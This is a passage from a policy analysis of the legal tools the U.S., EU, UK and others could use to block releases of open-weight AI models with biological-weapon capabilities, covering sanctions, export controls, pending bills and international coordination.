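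The government could easily point to an emergency, since President Clinton declared one over weapons of mass destruction in 1994 and his successors repeatedly renewed it. It would have more trouble showing a foreign interest in Model C, because the developer is American and foreigners may have no claim to the weights before the release. The government could argue that serving foreign users is enough. According to the Harvard Law Review, Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, but those sanctions restrict dealings with one country, not releases to the general public.

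IEEPA also exempts informational materials, which may include model weights. Treasury has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter. Officials who wanted to stop Model C within a month would find the Commerce power much easier to use.

Sanctions make more sense against a known company or group. Treasury could sanction a laboratory that was trying to make a weapon, which would bar Americans from providing it with services. Treasury could also sanction Model D's developer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions on Chinese companies that copy American models through distillation, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*.

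Such sanctions could disrupt commercial hosting more than private use. Moonshot's license for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to models and have annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. If Model D had a similar license and Treasury sanctioned its developer, a large American host couldn't lawfully sign the agreement, but someone using a downloaded copy privately wouldn't need one.

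### Chinese models on American servers

The most direct existing power over Model D is Commerce's program for foreign information and communications technology and services (ICTS) in US supply chains. It grew out of Executive Order 13873, which President Trump issued in 2019. Commerce can prohibit a transaction that poses an undue or unacceptable risk if a company under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary", such as China, designed, developed, made or supplied the technology.

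Just Security argues that Commerce could use the program to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending traffic to services in China. There are two useful precedents:

- In June 2024 Commerce banned the products of one company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. Russian law could force Kaspersky to cooperate with the intelligence services, and its software had privileged access to customers' computers.
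- In January 2025 Commerce defined a category of technology for internet-connected vehicles and banned it whenever the supplier was subject to Chinese or Russian jurisdiction.

The Kaspersky reasoning doesn't fit Model D well, because a model that an American company runs on its own servers doesn't have to send anything to China, and the developer can't update the company's copy. The vehicle rule is a better template because Commerce could define a category by test results, such as Chinese models above some level of biological ability.

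Even then, the rule would apply because of the developer's nationality rather than the model's dangerous abilities, so it would not cover a Swiss model with identical abilities. The executive order covers risks to the security and safety of Americans, which is broad enough to include biological weapons, but Commerce would have to explain why a Chinese origin mattered. It would also have to decide whether an American company's fine-tuned version of Model D was still Chinese technology.

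Because the program rests on IEEPA, it faces another legal problem. IEEPA protects both imports and exports of informational materials, but the nonproliferation exception to that protection refers only to exports. The government would therefore find a ban on Model D harder to defend than a license requirement for Model C.

An ICTS rule could remove Model D from large American hosting services, but an attacker with a copy could still load the weights onto ordinary rented cloud machines. The rule would not apply to Models A, B and C because their developers are American.

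Commerce can also put a foreign company on its Entity List, which restricts exports to that company. Downloading a file from a listed company isn't an export to it, so *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Axios, overstates the effect when it describes listing as effectively blocking American access to the company's technology. Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, is on the list, yet Just Security notes that the American coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have built Zhipu's models into their products.

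In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list, but the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. By mid-October, the government had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes procurement bans, technical defenses and support for American competitors instead of a general ban.

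### Bills that would let the government block a release

None of these powers lets officials simply forbid an American company to publish a dangerous model in the United States. Rep. Lieu's office similarly complained in July 2026 that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. Lieu and Rep. Moran proposed requiring developers to build in a shutdown mechanism. That would work for Model B, but Model C's developer couldn't shut down copies on other people's computers.

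The 2024 Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Critical Exports Act (ENFORCE Act) would have stayed within export law, giving BIS explicit authority to require licenses for "covered" AI systems and to regulate what US persons do with them. The definition, which Cremean quotes, included systems that perform very well at tasks posing a "serious risk" to US national security and foreign policy, or that "could foreseeably be modified" to do so. The bill expired in January 2025, when that Congress ended.

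That wording would cover a model that could help make a pathogen, but also many that would need much more training before they could. Cremean worried that it would slow early research and force universities to get licenses for foreign students. The added authority may not have been necessary, since BIS listed model weights in January 2025 without it. Above all, the bill would have controlled exports, so it could have stopped a domestic release only because foreigners could download the weights too.

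The three main proposals of 2026 are more direct:

| Proposal | Could the government stop a release at home? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ENFORCE Act | Only indirectly, through an export license | Expired in January 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, if officials judged the model dangerous | Introduced in July; its Democratic co-sponsor has since put forward a revised version |
| MONITOR Act | Yes, because an advanced model would need approval before release | Introduced in the Senate on December 3 |
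| SAFE AI Act | Yes, by order of the Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft |

All three 2026 proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will expire.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin announced the original Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, an original cosponsor, leads the revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined. Hashim and colleagues call the revised version the least prescriptive of the three because it sets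 no binding federal safety standards.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows how a domestic statute might define biological danger. A "catastrophic risk" includes a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model could contribute by giving help with a biological weapon, if that help "is not publicly available". The text excludes information that someone could find in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model).

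Under those last words, Model C's developer couldn't use the exclusion just because Model D gives the same answer, since Model D is itself a foundation model. The developer could still argue that Model D's help is "publicly available", so the bill leaves some doubt about how to treat foreign substitutes. ECRA's policy on foreign availability, by contrast, favors taking them into account. A test that ignores other AI models measures how much AI adds to the danger, not how much blocking one model would reduce it.

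Under the July text, a model's expected benefits are also weighed against the probability and size of the catastrophes it might cause. The text counts releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change in deployment that requires a new risk assessment. A company that had safely offered Model C online could therefore face new duties before releasing its weights.

The bill would not cover Model A at all, because it applies only to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. To owe a published safety plan and a yearly audit, a developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the July version "a visibility bill at heart", though one with emergency powers.

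Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to the news release carried by Targeted News Service. Its approval requirement would apply to Model C even if only Americans could download the weights. If a court treated weights as speech, the requirement would be a more obvious prior restraint than an export license. Congress could reduce that problem by setting firm deadlines and giving developers the prompt court review that ECRA denies them.

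Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Under the later draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. Models would also have to meet federal standards. Hashim and colleagues judge it the strongest of the three proposals. Maloy is its only Republican backer.

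Most of the draft would take effect after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. For Model C, those powers would matter more than the standards. Officials could halt the release without claiming that it was an export to the whole world, but they would still need evidence that the danger was serious and immediate, which existing tests might not provide.

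Anthropic has submitted its own draft to lawmakers. The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the draft would let the government block a launch over a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Biological weapons are one of the listed causes. The July FRONTIER text uses the same figures, so there is at least some agreement on the threshold for harm.

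The administration already influences releases without a statute. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the administration's unpublished review system as de facto licensing and says it isn't clear which models are covered. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reported in August that the voluntary review apparently left out open-weight models, both American and Chinese. If so, the review covered only models that a company can withdraw after release, because nobody can recall published weights.

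### The Australia Group, the European Union and the United Kingdom

Most of BIS's biological entries come from the Australia Group, which has no treaty and can't bind its members. Members agree by consensus on common lists of pathogens, toxins, equipment and related know-how, and each government then writes the controls into its own law.

The group's lists exclude basic scientific research. They also exclude technology and software "in the public domain", meaning available without restrictions on further dissemination. Adding model weights to the lists would therefore control private transfers of Model C but not later downloads of the published file. To control those downloads, members would also have to narrow the public-domain exclusion, much as BIS did for gun files.

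The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation explicitly defines exporting to include electronically sending software or technology to someone outside the EU or making it available to them. A European developer that posted listed weights on an open page would struggle to argue that it had not exported them. It would have to rely on the public-domain exclusion, which the Dutch court in the H5N1 case interpreted narrowly. The EU has no general equivalent of the deemed-export rule, so a laboratory in Germany could usually share the weights with a Chinese student working there.

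National authorities in EU countries can also require a license for an unlisted item by notifying the exporter that it is or may be intended for use in connection with biological weapons. This notice resembles an is-informed letter under section 744.4(b) and has much the same weakness for an open release, which has no identified user. The public domain exclusion is less of an obstacle, because it appears in the notes to the control list and might not limit notices about unlisted items.

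The United Kingdom kept an earlier version of the EU rules when it left the bloc, and it has further controls under its Export Control Act 2002. Those controls also cover electronic transfers and allow the government to issue notices about weapons of mass destruction. Ministers may not use the act to restrict scientific communication or "the making of information generally available to the public" unless the interference is necessary, and no greater than necessary.

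That is a useful example for any country that wants to control weights. The government can still restrict publication, but officials must justify the restriction, which the EAR don't expressly require. A British rule covering a few tested models might meet the standard, but a rule covering every model trained on viral sequences probably wouldn't. Like the American rules, the British and EU rules are export laws and give no general power to stop a release confined to the home country.

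### What a coordinated control would need

Governments would need a common definition before they could coordinate controls on biological model weights. They can easily agree on the name of a virus, but they have no agreed measure of how much a model helps someone make one. The definition would have to specify the tasks, the version of the model to test and the tools available for comparison.

Governments already have some basis for shared testing. In 2026 the US and British governments jointly assessed Kimi K3 and published the results within days, according to Just Security. Both belong to a group of ten governments that exchange methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Just Security estimates that a robust American testing operation would cost $60 million a year. But testing quickly isn't enough. The Just Security writer, who was then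 working on AI diplomacy at the State Department, saw American testers examine DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government for months.

The countries would also have to change their exclusions for published information together. Otherwise, a developer could publish weights from any country that had kept its exclusion. The countries would need a common license exception too, so that vaccine researchers and safety testers in member countries could exchange controlled weights without waiting for permission.

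Negotiating controls may also take too long. BIS's coordinated rule on DNA-synthesizer software took 11 months, which is longer than open models usually trail closed ones, so a control negotiated for one model could take effect after an equivalent model was public. To act faster, the group could agree on the tasks and the procedure in advance and let a smaller technical body add models to the list.

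China isn't a member of the Australia Group, though its companies publish most of the best open-weight models. It has its own export control law, and a 2004 UN Security Council resolution requires every country to control materials related to weapons of mass destruction. China could therefore apply a matching rule without joining the group.

It is uncertain whether China would want to do so. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* explains that China supports open weights partly to hedge against American chip controls and partly to spread its technical standards abroad. It also reports that Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" to balance the risks. Holding back only models with dangerous biological abilities could fit that approach, since China could continue publishing everything else.

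Goldsmith argues in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* that both countries have an interest in cooperating because neither can confine the danger to the other. He is right about the shared interest, but the existing treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, offers little help because it has had no system for verifying that its members comply since it entered into force in 1975.

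Parts of an agreement on weights would be easier to verify than a ban on biological weapons. Publication is visible, so each country could download and test the other's published models. But testing after publication comes too late to stop a model from spreading, and neither country would readily hand over an unreleased one. Each would have to test its own models before release, using agreed methods, and the other could check afterward whether it had reported the results honestly. Goldsmith also proposes common standards for screening the private development of dangerous biological agents. These may be an easier place to start, because neither country would have to give up publishing its models.
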